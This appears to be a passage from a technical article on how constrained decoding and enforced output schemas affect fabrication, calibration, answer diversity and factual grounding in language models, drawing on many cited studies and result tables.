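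Letting the model reason before answering didn't help here, though it does help with math problems. When the prompt set a minimum, Qwen3.5-9B padded 81 to 83 percent of its lists with reasoning on and 43 to 47 percent with it off. A search for telltale phrases found that, for 88 percent of the padded lists, the model had mentioned in its reasoning that the document held too few items.

### What providers advise

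OpenAI tells developers to include instructions for inputs that can't produce a valid response, and suggests having the model return empty values or a specific sentence. This helps only if the schema allows such an output, and a schema that accepts only a fixed list of sentiments does not.

Usman's results suggest that such an instruction is weak even in a prompt. In an earlier version of the task, telling models not to infer sentiment cut fabrication in free text from 39 to 4 percent. With required fields, the same instruction made no difference to GPT-5.5 or three of the open-weight models. It did stop Phi-4 from fabricating, but Phi-4 filled the form with nulls instead, which a decoder enforcing the schema would have blocked. Each model had only ten trials.

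*Structured output generating meaningless data*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, describes a similar problem in practice. A developer told GPT-5.2 to leave every field of an invoice form at its default value if it couldn't extract anything meaningful. When the developer gave it empty input in OpenAI's web-based testing tool, the model returned made-up values. The developer couldn't reproduce this when calling the model directly, so the testing tool may be the cause.

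Letting a field hold null is more reliable than an instruction alone, because the model can then leave the field empty without breaking the schema. *Controlled generation JSON output with null values*, a code sample for Google's Vertex AI service, recommends nullable fields for cases where the model lacks enough context. In OpenAI's example, a temperature unit can be text or null, but the list of permitted values contains only "F" and "C". Standard JSON Schema would require null in that list too, so developers who copy the example should check that the model can return null.

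Anthropic lets developers make fields optional, so that the model can omit them, but a single request can have at most 24 optional fields and 16 that accept more than one type, such as text or null. If a schema is too complex, Anthropic advises making fields required where possible and having the model supply a default value. This keeps the grammar small, but it leaves the model no way to mark an answer as missing unless the default means "unknown". Anthropic's Java library makes every field required when it generates a schema from a program's own data classes, even fields the developer has marked as optional. A developer with a long form can stay within the limits by adding a text entry such as "not stated" to each fixed list of allowed values, which doesn't add a second type.

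The two companies also differ on minimum list lengths, with OpenAI's decoder able to enforce any minimum and Anthropic's only zero or one. A developer who wants at least three entries from Anthropic's model has to ask for them in the prompt or a field's description. In *Padding to k*, asking this way caused much less padding than enforcing the minimum. Anthropic's decoder can still rule out an empty list by enforcing a minimum of one.

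OpenAI and Anthropic both let safety refusals override the schema. OpenAI returns the refusal in a separate field, and Anthropic includes the policy category that triggered it. Anthropic warns that these refusals arrive as successful responses, so software that monitors only error rates will miss them. Developers shouldn't rely on a refusal to signal a missing transcript, because a missing transcript is not a safety problem.

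### Exclusion or compliance

To tell whether a schema caused a fabrication by excluding the honest answer, we need to know what the model would have written if that answer had been allowed. GPT-5.5 fabricated every time without an escape value and never with one, so the missing option was clearly responsible. But no decoder was enforcing the schema, so GPT-5.5 could have refused in prose, as Haiku did, and instead fabricated to comply with the request. An enforced schema would have made an honest answer impossible with any sampler.

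For the five models that Usman ran with enforcement, the schema without escape values excluded the honest answer, but allowing that answer changed nothing. These models fabricate when evidence is missing, whatever the format, so their fabrications are poor evidence about the effect of constraints.

*Padding to k* shows the effects of both causes. When the minimum was only in the prompt, the models could still return a short list, so the rise from 34.5 to 55.4 percent is due to compliance. Enforcing the minimum, with the prompt unchanged, raised the figure to 90.1 percent. Even under enforcement, the models could have reported the shortage, because each entry was free text and the researchers would have counted "none" in the spare places as correct. Only 4.0 percent of the outputs flagged the shortage in this or any other way, compared with 48.0 percent when the instruction offered "N/A".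 Evidently, many of the models would report a gap if told how.

The other half of the lists were still padded, so adding an escape value does not guarantee that a model will use it. A developer can check this with little effort by deleting the passage that contains the answer from a few dozen real inputs and counting how often the model still fills the field with an answer.

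## What constraints do to confidence and calibration

Sampler bias makes outputs less truthful only if a model's low-probability answers are more often false. The same condition determines whether a developer can use the model's probabilities to flag doubtful entries for a person to check.

### Are improbable answers more often false?

Correct answers are more probable than false ones on average, but many false answers are also highly probable. *HACK* (2025) examined hallucinations on questions to which the models knew the answer. At every threshold it set for certainty, a larger share of correct answers than of hallucinations counted as certain. Still, 9 to 43 percent of the hallucinations were high-certainty, depending on the model, the prompt and the measure of certainty. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) found that about 20 percent of hallucinations were high-certainty in one test of a Mistral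 model, and also found such errors in larger and instruction-tuned models.

When a model fills in forms, its token probabilities are a weak guide to which entries are right. *Beyond Logprobs* (2026) tested them on an invoice benchmark with 55 fields, where leading models get 26 percent of the fields wrong. The average log-probability of an entry's tokens had an AUROC of 0.705. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right entry scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Any practical cut-off on this score let every entry through. Many of the errors came from smudged scans and ambiguous layouts, where a model can misread a 3 as an 8 and still give the 8 a high probability.

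Loula and colleagues measured the correlation between a constrained answer's estimated probability and its score. They grouped the ten drafts for each problem by meaning and added up the importance weights in each group to estimate that answer's probability.

| Task | Grammar and weights only | With content checks and resampling |
|---|---|---|
| SQL queries | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Molecules | 0.22 | 0.83 |
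| Data-science code | 0.22 | 0.37 |
| Planning goals | 0.14 | 0.79 |

The middle column tests the premise better because the content checks bring in outside information. In that column, the model's probabilities track correctness closely for SQL and barely at all for planning goals. This fits the accuracy results, where the weights alone helped with SQL but not with goals. The data-science task had no grammar, so its weights in the middle column were all equal, and the 0.22 measures only how well agreement among the drafts predicted a right answer.

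In one case, ignoring the model's confidence worked better than using it. Wijesiri, de Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Confident but Wrong*, trained small models to correct machine translations from English into Sinhala, and penalized each departure from the original translation. On literary texts, a fixed penalty left an error rate of 24.98, compared with 25.37 and 25.72 for two versions that took confidence into account. If the model's confident edits had been good, relaxing the penalty on them would have helped. The unedited translations also scored 24.98, so the most the fixed penalty achieved was to stop the model from editing.

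### Before and after post-training

Post-training turns a base model into an assistant through methods such as instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards the kinds of answers people prefer. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) concludes that base models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and that post-training worsens calibration even when it improves the answers.

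There is a theoretical reason to expect this. Training a base model to predict the next token of existing text discourages overconfidence, because it heavily penalizes the model for giving a low probability to the token that actually came next. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) argues that such training should calibrate a model's probabilities over the meanings of its answers, provided that the model can estimate how likely it is to give each answer before it writes the first token. The argument doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, which has a different objective. It also fails when the model writes out its reasoning before answering, because the model may not be able to predict which answer it will reach.

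*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites evidence that reward models, which score answers during reinforcement learning, often favour confident answers whether or not they are right. Most benchmarks also give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so guessing can raise a model's score but not lower it.

Researchers usually measure the damage with the expected calibration error (ECE). They group answers by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers in each group, and average the gaps, weighting larger groups more. If a model has 90 percent confidence in a group of answers and 60 percent of them are right, the gap is 0.30. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) found an ECE above 0.3 for every model it tested on mathematics problems, mostly because of overconfidence. Further reinforcement learning on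 problems with checkable answers made the overconfidence worse.

Nearly all the models that developers constrain have been through post-training, so they are probably overconfident even before a mask is applied. But an overconfident model can still rank its answers well, and choosing between two permitted answers depends on their ranking.

### How a true answer loses to a likely mistake

Probability and truth come apart for two main reasons. Some mistakes are common in the text that models learn from, and a true answer may be spread over many wordings, as in the earlier potato example. Both happen at once if a model answers the question "Which planet is the hottest?" with these invented probabilities:

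| Reply | Unconstrained model | Only planet names allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.45 | 0.64 |
| Venus | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| It's Venus. | 0.20 | 0 |
| The answer is Venus. | 0.10 | 0 |

The correct answer is Venus, but Mercury is a natural mistake because it is closest to the Sun. When replies are grouped by meaning, the model gives Venus a total probability of 0.55. Its most likely single reply, however, is "Mercury". A form that accepts only the planet's name excludes replies that hold more than half of Venus's probability, so the database receives "Mercury" with a confidence of 64 percent. A model that is perfectly calibrated over meanings can therefore be badly calibrated when it fills in a form.

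### What the mask does to a score

In the earlier example of a review that doesn't reveal the customer's mood, the permitted labels together had only 10 percent of the model's probability before the mask. The mask raised the probability of "positive" from 6 percent to 60 percent. When the mask allows only one token, that token's probability becomes 100 percent, however low it was before. In the *Jane Eyre* example, the mask raised the probability of "Dickinson" after "Emily" from 1.8 percent to 100 percent.

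Forced tokens also inflate confidence scores that are averaged over the whole output. Suppose the JSON object with the label "positive" takes ten tokens, and the mask forces nine of them. After masking, those nine each have a probability of 100 percent and the label has 60 percent, so the geometric mean (the usual average for token probabilities) is 95 percent. Scoring only the label avoids this.

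The probability before the mask isn't a good measure either, because it understates confidence when the constraint removes other wordings of the same answer. If the model would have written "The review is positive" in the other 90 percent of cases, then 6 percent is far too low. The probability after the mask is too high when the constraint removes expressions of doubt.

This distinction also explains why Schall and de Melo found that constraints push models into lower-confidence text, while others criticize constraints for inflating confidence. Both can be true of the same output, because the mask forces the model to write text to which it assigned a low probability, and rescaling then raises that probability.

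Rescaled scores aren't always high. In the algebra example from Reddy and colleagues, the wrong answer 27 scored only 46 percent under the mask, with the rest spread over other numbers. After a free draft, the right answer scored almost 100 percent. On GSM8K, they report an average confidence of 0.393 for Llama-3.2-3B with masking alone and 0.527 with a draft. The second figure includes the draft's probability, so the two don't measure the same thing, and neither shows whether confidence matched accuracy. Some of the rise could also come from showing the model its own work. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* cites a finding that instruction-tuned models are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from a user.

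Software differs in whether it reports a token's probability before or after the mask is applied. *Video-HopChain* (2026), a method for training models to reason about video, uses a sampling engine that reports it after. To make the model explore, the method sometimes bans the most probable token and samples from the rest. The banned tokens had an average probability of 98 percent, so a token with a 1 percent probability before the mask would typically be reported at about 50 percent. The training code has to correct for this.

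A developer can find out with a single request whether another system reports probabilities from before or after the mask is applied. If the only permitted answer is absurd, such as "zebra" for the sentiment of a review, a score near 100 percent means that the reported probabilities were calculated after the mask.

### Low feasible mass as a warning

Software that has both numbers can calculate the feasible mass (the probability on permitted tokens) and flag outputs where it is low. Lee tested how well this works with small Qwen3 models that had to name a tool or answer "None". For each request, Lee recorded the feasible mass at the first token and checked whether the mask turned a correct refusal into a wrong answer. Feasible mass did not predict these errors when it was above about 0.52, but below that the errors rose steeply.

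Lee added this analysis after seeing the results, and no single threshold holds across models. With English requests to Qwen3-4B, the mask overturned at most 11 percent of correct refusals in any group with feasible mass above 0.85. In the group with the lowest feasible mass, between 0.37 and 0.74, it overturned 71 percent. For the same group in Korean, it overturned 13 percent. The groups are small (the 71 percent comes from 35 runs, or about seven requests), and for the smallest model, feasible mass did not predict how often the mask overturned correct refusals.

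False alarms are a bigger problem. In the main experiment, Lee gave the models plain text to continue. When Lee sent the same English requests through a chat template, the markup that separates the turns of a conversation, the median feasible mass for Qwen3-1.7B fell from 0.67 to almost zero. The model had begun to repeat the cue "tool:" before its answer, and no permitted answer starts that way. Yet when no mask was applied, the share of unreadable replies fell from 15.0 to 0.2 percent with the template, and the model declined more accurately.

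A developer who used feasible mass as an alarm would have flagged nearly every one of these requests. Saving the most probable token the mask removed would help to tell the cases apart. If that token is "tool", the mask has probably removed a preamble. If it starts a phrase like "Cannot tell", the mask may have removed the honest answer. The opening brace of a JSON object should not trigger the alarm, since every valid output starts with it.

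Feasible mass may be more useful for comparing several outputs for the same question. Reddy and colleagues suggest writing several drafts, filling in the form from each, and keeping the form with the highest total log feasible mass. But in their test with up to 13 drafts, they chose the draft by majority vote, so the test doesn't show how well their suggestion works.

### Two tests of calibration under a constraint

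Only two studies since 2025 appear to have measured calibration under a constraint. Both concern classification, where a model picks a label from a fixed list.

Badhe, Tiwari and Shah (2026), in *The Silent Vote*, blame overconfidence on the rescaling. If a text is thrilling and the permitted labels are "joy" and "sadness", the mask discards the probability of "thrilling" and similar words. As a remedy, they take the 50 most likely tokens before the mask is applied and count each one toward the labels it resembles, based on how similar the model's internal representations of the words are. They tested two small models on a set of Reddit comments with 28 emotion labels and on online comments whose toxicity people had disagreed about.

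| Model and data | ECE with ordinary rescaling | ECE with related words counted |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, emotions | 0.574 | 0.069 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, toxicity | 0.482 | 0.108 |
| Phi-4-mini, toxicity | 0.395 | 0.092 |

These improvements are large, but they don't prove that the mask caused the original errors. Badhe and colleagues had no unconstrained condition, and the models were poor at the task (Qwen's F1 score on emotions was 0.229). For an overconfident model that is usually wrong, any method that spreads probability more evenly will lower the ECE. Temperature scaling, a standard correction, does this, but they didn't compare their method with it. But their method also raised the F1 score to 0.267 and the AUROC from 0.712 to 0.763, so the related words seem to carry some real information.

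Cook and Song (2026), in *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers*, ran a much broader test in November 2026. They used eleven open-weight models and five datasets with between 3 and 151 labels, and averaged the results over nine of the models. One way of scoring a label multiplies its token probabilities before the mask and then rescales across the whole list. Another rescales among the permitted tokens at every step and multiplies the results. Cook and Song don't describe them this way, but the former is exact conditioning on the list and the latter is token masking, so their table also compares the two samplers:

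| Output and source of confidence | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free text, treated as certain | 0.724 | 0.500 | 0.276 |
| Requested JSON, treated as certain | 0.723 | 0.500 | 0.277 |
| Enforced label, exact conditioning | 0.723 | 0.764 | 0.223 |
| Enforced label, masking | 0.723 | 0.763 | 0.223 |
| Enforced JSON, exact conditioning | 0.713 | 0.760 | 0.222 |
| Enforced JSON, masking | 0.715 | 0.762 | 0.222 |
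| Requested JSON, stated percentage | 0.722 | 0.658 | 0.212 |
| Requested JSON, confidence in words | 0.723 | 0.636 | 0.150 |
| Ten free-text samples, share that agree | 0.724 | 0.569 | 0.254 |

Sampler bias made almost no difference to accuracy or calibration, as we would expect when the prompt lists the labels and the models nearly always answer with one of them. Bias was still possible because some labels, such as "very positive" and "very negative", shared their opening tokens. Enforcing JSON lowered accuracy by about one point compared with requesting it and left calibration unchanged.

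The token probabilities separated right labels from wrong ones fairly well but were poorly calibrated. Their ECE was 0.223, which is not much better than treating every label as certain. The models were right 72 percent of the time, so if the whole gap is overconfidence, their average confidence was about 95 percent. A different confidence formula, which adjusts for the number of tokens at which the labels differ, lowered the ECE to 0.185 for the same enforced labels. Cook and Song expect temperature scaling on a small set of labelled examples to lower it further, but they didn't test this.

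Both studies rescale over the labels in every token-based method, so neither shows whether a label's original probability, before the mask, would have been better calibrated. Two of Cook and Song's datasets also include a catch-all label, such as "NOT ENOUGH INFO" for a claim that the evidence doesn't settle. Nobody seems to have measured calibration when the right answer is missing from the list. Rescaling should do the most harm in that case, because every forced label is wrong and the calibration error equals the average confidence.

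### Confidence as a field in the form

Some schemas include a field for the model's stated confidence. That number depends heavily on the response format, even though a mask doesn't rescale it the way it rescales token probabilities. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) elicited confidence as a number from 0 to 100, as one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and in a format that let the model pass on the question. If the formats measured the same thing, their results should agree closely. The study's target, set in advance, was a rank correlation of at least 0.60 between any two formats, but the highest it found was 0.25. The correlation between the number and the labels was 0.13.

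One reason is that the confidence scores hardly varied. The model gave a score of 90 or more in 13,121 of 15,000 answers, yet it declined to answer 27 percent of those same questions when it was allowed to. Giving a model the option to decline may therefore show developers uncertainty that a confidence field misses.

Cook and Song's results also depend on the format. Stating confidence in words, from "not at all confident" to "completely confident", gave the best average calibration in their study. But the five-step scale is coarse, and its AUROC was only 0.636, so the method is worse at finding the wrong labels. Putting the confidence field after the answer instead of before it also helped slightly. On the invoices in *Beyond Logprobs*, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.692, separating right from wrong entries about as weakly as token probabilities did.

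### Agreement between repeated answers

When software doesn't report probabilities, a developer can ask the same question several times and use the share of matching answers as the confidence. If a mask is on, that share estimates the probability after masking. For the uninformative review, a developer could not learn from any number of repeats that the model would have written "cannot tell" without the mask.

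Asking for a format can make answers less varied, even without a mask. Parikh (2026), in *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models*, gave 44 models 31 short tasks with many acceptable answers, such as "Name a tree", and asked for the answer either as a single word in plain chat or as JSON. For "Pick a word", "serendipity" rose from 41 percent of answers in plain chat to 64 percent in JSON, and the number of different words fell from 52 to 36. Across all the tasks, the models' answers were more alike in JSON. XML had a similar effect, but YAML and CSV had no reliable effect over the full set of tasks. Parikh suspects that training models to use tools is mainly responsible, since tool calls commonly use JSON or XML.

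Parikh measured how surprising each model's answers were given those of the other models. Across the 36 models whose providers could enforce the JSON schema, the average was 1.79 bits in chat, 1.56 when the prompt requested JSON and 1.53 when the provider also enforced it, so the request accounted for nearly all of the drop.

Most of the narrowing happened between models rather than within them. When Parikh asked each model the same thing four times, the format reduced the average number of different answers only from about 1.7 to 1.6. Confidence estimated from repeated samples of one model would therefore rise only slightly in most cases. It would rise more for a few models, such as DeepSeek V3.2, which dropped from about 2.2 different answers to 1.7. The problem is greater for a developer who polls several models and trusts their agreement, because the format makes the models agree more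 often.

A model can also give the same answer every time within each format, but a different answer in each. Asked 20 times for a fruit, GPT-5.6 Terra always said mango in chat and always said apple in JSON. Asked for a colour, Claude Fable 5 never said cerulean in chat and always did in JSON. So 20 matching answers can reflect the format of the request as much as anything the model knows. The study doesn't show that JSON makes models agree on falsehoods, because none of these answers is wrong.

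On tasks with right and wrong answers, agreement among samples was a poor guide to correctness, even in free text. In Cook and Song's study, the share of ten samples that matched had an AUROC of 0.569, compared with about 0.76 for token probabilities. They used a low sampling temperature, which makes samples more alike, so agreement might work better with more varied samples. A developer can test how well agreement predicts correctness by sampling in the application's output format on questions with known answers.

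## Constraints that keep outputs closer to the facts

A constraint can also give a model information it lacks, as the list of valid functions did in the TensorFlow test. Developers do the same for names, facts, quotations and references by building the set of permitted outputs from a database or a source document. The mask then blocks anything that isn't in that source, but the model can still choose the wrong item from it.

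| Permitted outputs | How the software finds them | What the mask guarantees | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names of entities | Looks up database entries that could match a name in the text | The entity is in the database | Whether the text means that entity |
| Paths in a knowledge graph | Follows recorded facts outward from the entities in the question | Every step is in the graph | Whether the path answers the question |
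| Passages of a source | Indexes the text | The source contains those words | Whether they support the claim |
| Document identifiers | Lists the documents in the collection | The document exists | Whether it is relevant |

To restrict output to a list of names, the software stores the names in a trie and permits only tokens that continue one of them. Restricting output to quoted passages is harder because a quotation can start at any word and stop at any later one. *From RAG to RICHES* (2024) uses an FM-index, a compressed index that finds every token that follows a given string anywhere in a collection. The lookup time doesn't grow with the size of the collection.

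A stricter rule works when the output has to repeat the whole input. In *Cross-Lingual Transfer for Low-Resource Natural Language Processing* (2025), a model labels names by copying a sentence and adding tags, and the mask makes it reproduce the sentence's words in order. This prevents invented words, which are very common when a model trained in one language labels text in another, but the model can still put a tag in the wrong place.

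### Entities and extracted facts

Entity disambiguation means deciding which database entry a name refers to. "DC", for example, could mean direct current or the American capital. In 2023, *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* tested two masks for this task. The first allowed any of about 470,000 entries, and the second allowed only the candidates for the name in question, usually a few dozen. Across six datasets, LLaMA-33B chose the right entry an average of 54.1 percent of the time without a mask, 68.2 percent with the first mask and 80.3 percent with the second.

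Some of the first gain probably comes from spelling, since a model that writes "Hendrix" gets no credit if the catalogue has "Jimi Hendrix". The second gain comes from the candidate lists, which were part of the datasets and had already excluded nearly all the wrong answers. Spelling can't explain this gain, because both masks guarantee a catalogue name.

In the same paper's Wikidata task, each fact is a triplet of subject, relation and object, and the mask applies to both names and relations. With the mask, 39.3 percent of LLaMA-33B's triplets were correct, up from 14.1 percent without it, and the model found 33.2 percent of the passage's facts, up from 23.1 percent. About six in ten triplets were still wrong, although all of them used real entities and a real relation. A current model would no doubt make fewer errors, but under this mask its errors would still look like valid database records.

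Newer models also produce nonexistent entries when their output is unconstrained. *Contextual Augmentation for Entity Linking using Large Language Models* (Vollmers, Zahera and colleagues, 2025) reports that a model occasionally named Wikipedia pages that don't exist. The researchers addressed this with a dictionary of all the page titles.

### Paths through a knowledge graph

A knowledge graph stores facts as links between entities, such as "Alice, married to, Bob". *Graph-constrained Reasoning* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) uses one to control how a model reasons about a question. The software collects every path of up to two links from the entities in the question, writes each path out as text and stores the results in a trie. The model then writes a path, restricted to those in the trie, and an answer without that restriction. It produces ten such pairs, which a second, general-purpose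 model uses to give the final answer.

Luo and colleagues measured the effect of the mask by checking whether the path was in the graph when the system answered correctly. With the mask, it always was, as the method guarantees. Without the mask, on a set of complex questions called CWQ, the system answered almost as many questions correctly, but only 48.1 percent of the right answers came with a path in the graph. In one case, the unmasked model wrote that the American football player JaMarcus Russell was born in Tampa and then correctly answered that he is from Mobile, Alabama. On CWQ, the mask made the stated reasons more accurate but improved the answers only slightly. On an easier set, WebQSP, it improved both.

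A real path can still be the wrong one. The results on WebQSP depended heavily on which model chose the paths, even though the mask guaranteed that all of them were real. ChatGPT gave the final answer in every row of this table:

| Paths given to ChatGPT | Questions with a correct answer |
|---|---|
| None | 59.3% |
| Chosen by Llama-3.1-8B, not trained for the task | 28.3% |
| Chosen by Llama-3.1-70B, not trained for the task | 38.5% |
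| Chosen by Qwen2-0.5B, trained for the task | 87.5% |
| Chosen by Llama-3.1-8B, trained for the task | 92.7% |

When an untrained model supplied the facts, ChatGPT gave far fewer right answers than it did with no facts at all, even though the facts were real. The prompts differed, so the comparison with the first row is rough, but ChatGPT presumably relied on paths that had nothing to do with the question. After training on questions and suitable paths, a model with half a billion parameters was far more useful than an untrained one with 70 billion.

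A path can lead to the right answer without proving it. Asked who the historian Niall Ferguson's wife is, the masked model went from Ferguson to one of his children and from the child to its other parent, Ayaan Hirsi Ali. The answer is correct, but having a child together doesn't show that two people are married. Luo and colleagues count this as faithful reasoning because both links are in the graph. They also assume the graph's facts are true, since people have usually verified them, but if the graph is out of date, the mask will enforce outdated facts.

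*Reason-Align-Respond* (2025) uses the same kind of mask and adds a step that extends incomplete paths. Like the original, it relies on a final, general-purpose model to compare several paths. Accuracy depends heavily on that final model. When Luo and colleagues left it out and used the path-writing model's own answers, only 58.0 percent were right on WebQSP and 32.8 percent on CWQ.

### Real documents and well-formed references

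In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software finds relevant documents and puts them in the prompt, and the model cites them in its answer. *Guided Decoding and Its Critical Role in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Uğur, Yılmaz and colleagues, 2025) compares three masking tools (Outlines, XGrammar and LM Format Enforcer) on questions about Turkish legal documents, with different numbers of worked examples in the prompt. The document identifiers are long strings such as "344.0321.DOR.2021_1630505603_page_623", in which a model can easily get a digit wrong. The ranges below show the lowest and highest rates of false references among the three tools.

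| Worked examples | Qwen2.5-72B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.49–0.65% | 3.06–3.20% |
| One | 0.32–0.73% | 0.24–0.53% |
| Two | 0.12–0.30% | 0.06–0.48% |

These rates are low, but Uğur and colleagues report no results without a mask, so we can't tell how much the mask contributed. The choice of tool mattered little, and no tool was consistently best. For Llama, giving it one example reduced false references far more than switching tools did.

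As described, the mask enforced the format of an identifier, so it would have accepted a well-formed identifier for a document that doesn't exist. The software already has the identifiers of the documents it put in the prompt, so a developer can easily make the mask accept only those. The model then can't invent a reference, though it can still cite the wrong document.

Longer lists bring back sampler bias. In generative retrieval, a model answers a search query by writing the identifier of a relevant document, and the mask permits only identifiers in the collection. *Constrained Auto-Regressive Decoding Constrains Generative Retrieval* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examines how well this would work with a model that knows exactly how relevant every possible document is.

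Even this model would be biased under a mask, because it predicts what would be relevant but has no information about which documents the collection lacks. Like the model that began with "Emily" in the *Jane Eyre* example, it can start an identifier whose most relevant endings are not in the collection.

Wu and colleagues derive a rough lower limit on this error for a large vocabulary. If the collection is a random sample containing a share p of all possible documents, the KL divergence between the correct and masked distributions at the first token is at least about

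$$\frac{0.05\,A}{p}$$

Here A measures how concentrated relevance is on a few documents, so the limit rises when the collection is small or when only a few documents are relevant, as most people searching for something specific would expect. The error disappears if the model trains on the same collection it searches, but then a developer can't simply swap in a new list of documents.

### Real quotations

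A mask can also guarantee that a quotation is genuine. In *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*, Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues (2026) had models follow every claim with a document identifier and a supporting quotation. They compared three methods: only asking the model for exact quotations, enforcing them with a mask that permits only text from the cited document, and letting the model write freely, then replacing each inexact quotation with the closest passage in the document.

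The scores show how well the quotations matched the passages marked as correct evidence, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Model and method | ASQA (general knowledge) | BioASQ (medicine) | ExpertQA (32 fields) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, requested | 12.8 | 6.2 | 5.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, enforced | 55.1 | 17.4 | 27.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, matched afterwards | 61.9 | 24.2 | 28.4 |
| Gemma-3-12B, requested | 12.4 | 28.8 | 16.0 |
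| Gemma-3-12B, enforced | 30.0 | 20.8 | 27.3 |
| Gemma-3-12B, matched afterwards | 41.8 | 20.9 | 30.1 |

Enforcement usually helped a lot, but matching afterwards did better in all six comparisons and also produces genuine quotations. Yeginbergen and colleagues explain that strict enforcement is too rigid because models often get a few words of a quotation wrong. Sampler bias may also contribute. If the model opens a quotation with words from the wrong passage, the mask forces it to continue with that passage, whereas a program that works from the finished text can still find the intended one.

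Both models found the right document more reliably than the right passage. With enforcement, Qwen3-8B's document scores were 74.6 on ASQA and 65.8 on ExpertQA. A document's position in the prompt also seems to have affected whether it was cited, since 81.8 percent of the citations on BioASQ were to the first two of five documents.

The low passage scores may exaggerate the problem, since more than one passage can support a claim. GPT-5.4 gave all three methods high average ratings when it judged whether the quotations supported the claims. But each claim is generated before its quotation, so a mask on the quotation can only ensure that the quotation is real, not correct a false claim.

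A quotation can also start or stop in the wrong place. In *When Copying Is Hard*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked three models to reproduce specific passages exactly, with and without a mask that allowed only continuations found in the source. The average success rate across four kinds of text was almost unchanged, at 51.9 percent without the mask and 51.6 percent with it. The mask raised the score on computer code from 76.9 to 89.4 percent, but lowered the score on contracts from 13.7 percent to zero because the clauses had to go inside JSON, which the mask didn't allow for.

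The mask can't determine where an extract should start and stop, because any shorter or longer stretch would also be genuine source text. In one example without a mask, a model was asked to extract the full procedure for inserting genes into cells from a scientific article, but it stopped after the first sentence and left out the next, which describes the control group. A mask would have allowed the same omission. Zhang and colleagues trained a small add-on to judge when to start and stop copying, and the average score rose to 70.3 percent.

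### When the right answer is not on the list

Suppose an 1890s newspaper mentions a baker named John Smith who has no entry in the database. An unconstrained model might link his name to an invented page called "John Smith (baker)", and the link would fail when clicked. A mask that permits only existing entries forces the model to pick a different John Smith, perhaps the English explorer. That link leads to a real page with dates and a portrait, so the error is harder to notice.

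A simple check against the database catches an invented entry but not a real entry that is the wrong answer. A mask can therefore raise accuracy and still leave more errors undetected, as in the three-digit example.

Tests of entity linking, the task of connecting names in a text to database entries, often miss this problem because they leave out names that have no entry. *Multilingual Entity Linking Using Dense Retrieval* (2024) notes this gap, but its own test data also contain no such names. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* removed 39 of about 24,000 names from the full-catalogue test because they had no entry, and 97 from the other test because they had no candidates. These numbers are small in news and web text, but archives mention many people who aren't in any database.

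In *Beyond Single-Negative Preference*, Nguyen, Boros and colleagues (2026) measured the problem in historical newspapers. In their system, one model suggests candidates for each name, software discards those without a database entry, and a second model picks one of the rest or answers that there is no match. On four French and German test sets, the first stage found the right entry for 83.4 to 88.5 percent of the names that had one. When a name had no entry, the first stage correctly returned nothing only 17.0 to 40.7 percent of the time, and otherwise it usually offered a plausible real entity.

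This system checks finished names instead of masking tokens, so the figures don't directly measure constrained decoding. A mask with no escape value would do worse because it would have to return an entry every time.

Knowledge graphs have gaps too. *Topology-Aware Reasoning over Incomplete Knowledge Graph with Graph-Based Soft Prompting* (2026) removed links around the entities in each question. Every method became less accurate, and methods that follow recorded links step by step lost the most accuracy. *MissDiag* (2026) found that losing facts next to the answer did the most consistent harm, while losing context around the starting point sometimes made no difference or helped. A mask that permits only recorded paths probably has the same weakness, because the model can't write the correct path if its last link is missing from the graph.

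### Leaving room for "none of these"

Models tend to choose a real candidate even when the list includes a "no match" option. *It's All About the Confidence* (Santini, van Erp and Alam, 2026) reduced this bias by using one prompt to decide whether any candidate fits and another to choose which. With two prompts, the model identified more of the names that had no entry. But in collections where nearly every name had an entry, it too often answered "no match", and a single prompt worked better.

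Training also helps. Nguyen, Boros and colleagues trained the second model to prefer "no match" over every candidate when the database had no entry. On 3,636 cases that involved missing entries or gaps in the database, accuracy rose from 48.4 to 62.1 percent.

Another approach is to accept a candidate only if it scores clearly higher than the others. *Musical Heritage Historical Entity Linking* (Graciotti, Lazzari and colleagues, 2025) applies this rule to similarity scores from a smaller, specialized model. If no candidate is clearly ahead, the system returns "no match". It picked a wrong entity instead of the right one in only 3 percent of cases, but it sometimes rejects a correct entry because a similar one scores almost as high.

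A model can also return an empty answer just because it is short. In the triplet task, the grammar allowed an empty list for passages that contain no facts. When *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* used beam search to look for the most likely output, LLaMA-13B returned the empty list every time. An empty list needs only one token, while a list of facts needs many, and each additional token lowers the output's total probability. Favouring longer outputs solved the problem, but it presumably also makes the model less likely to return an empty list when the passage contains no facts.

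The software around a model can also decline to answer. If a model fails to produce a valid citation, the quotation system from Yeginbergen and colleagues gives it three more attempts and, if those fail, replies that it cannot answer from the documents. The system gave this reply about 40 percent of the time on ASQA, where many documents give only background. Users would get fewer answers, but none that rests on an unrelated quotation just because the format required one.

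Medical databases often arrange their terms from general to specific. *Exploring Partial Knowledge Base Inference in Biomedical Entity Linking* (2023) suggests that when the exact term is missing, the system could link to a broader one. If the database had no entry for a rare form of anaemia, the system would return "anaemia", which is less informative but still true.
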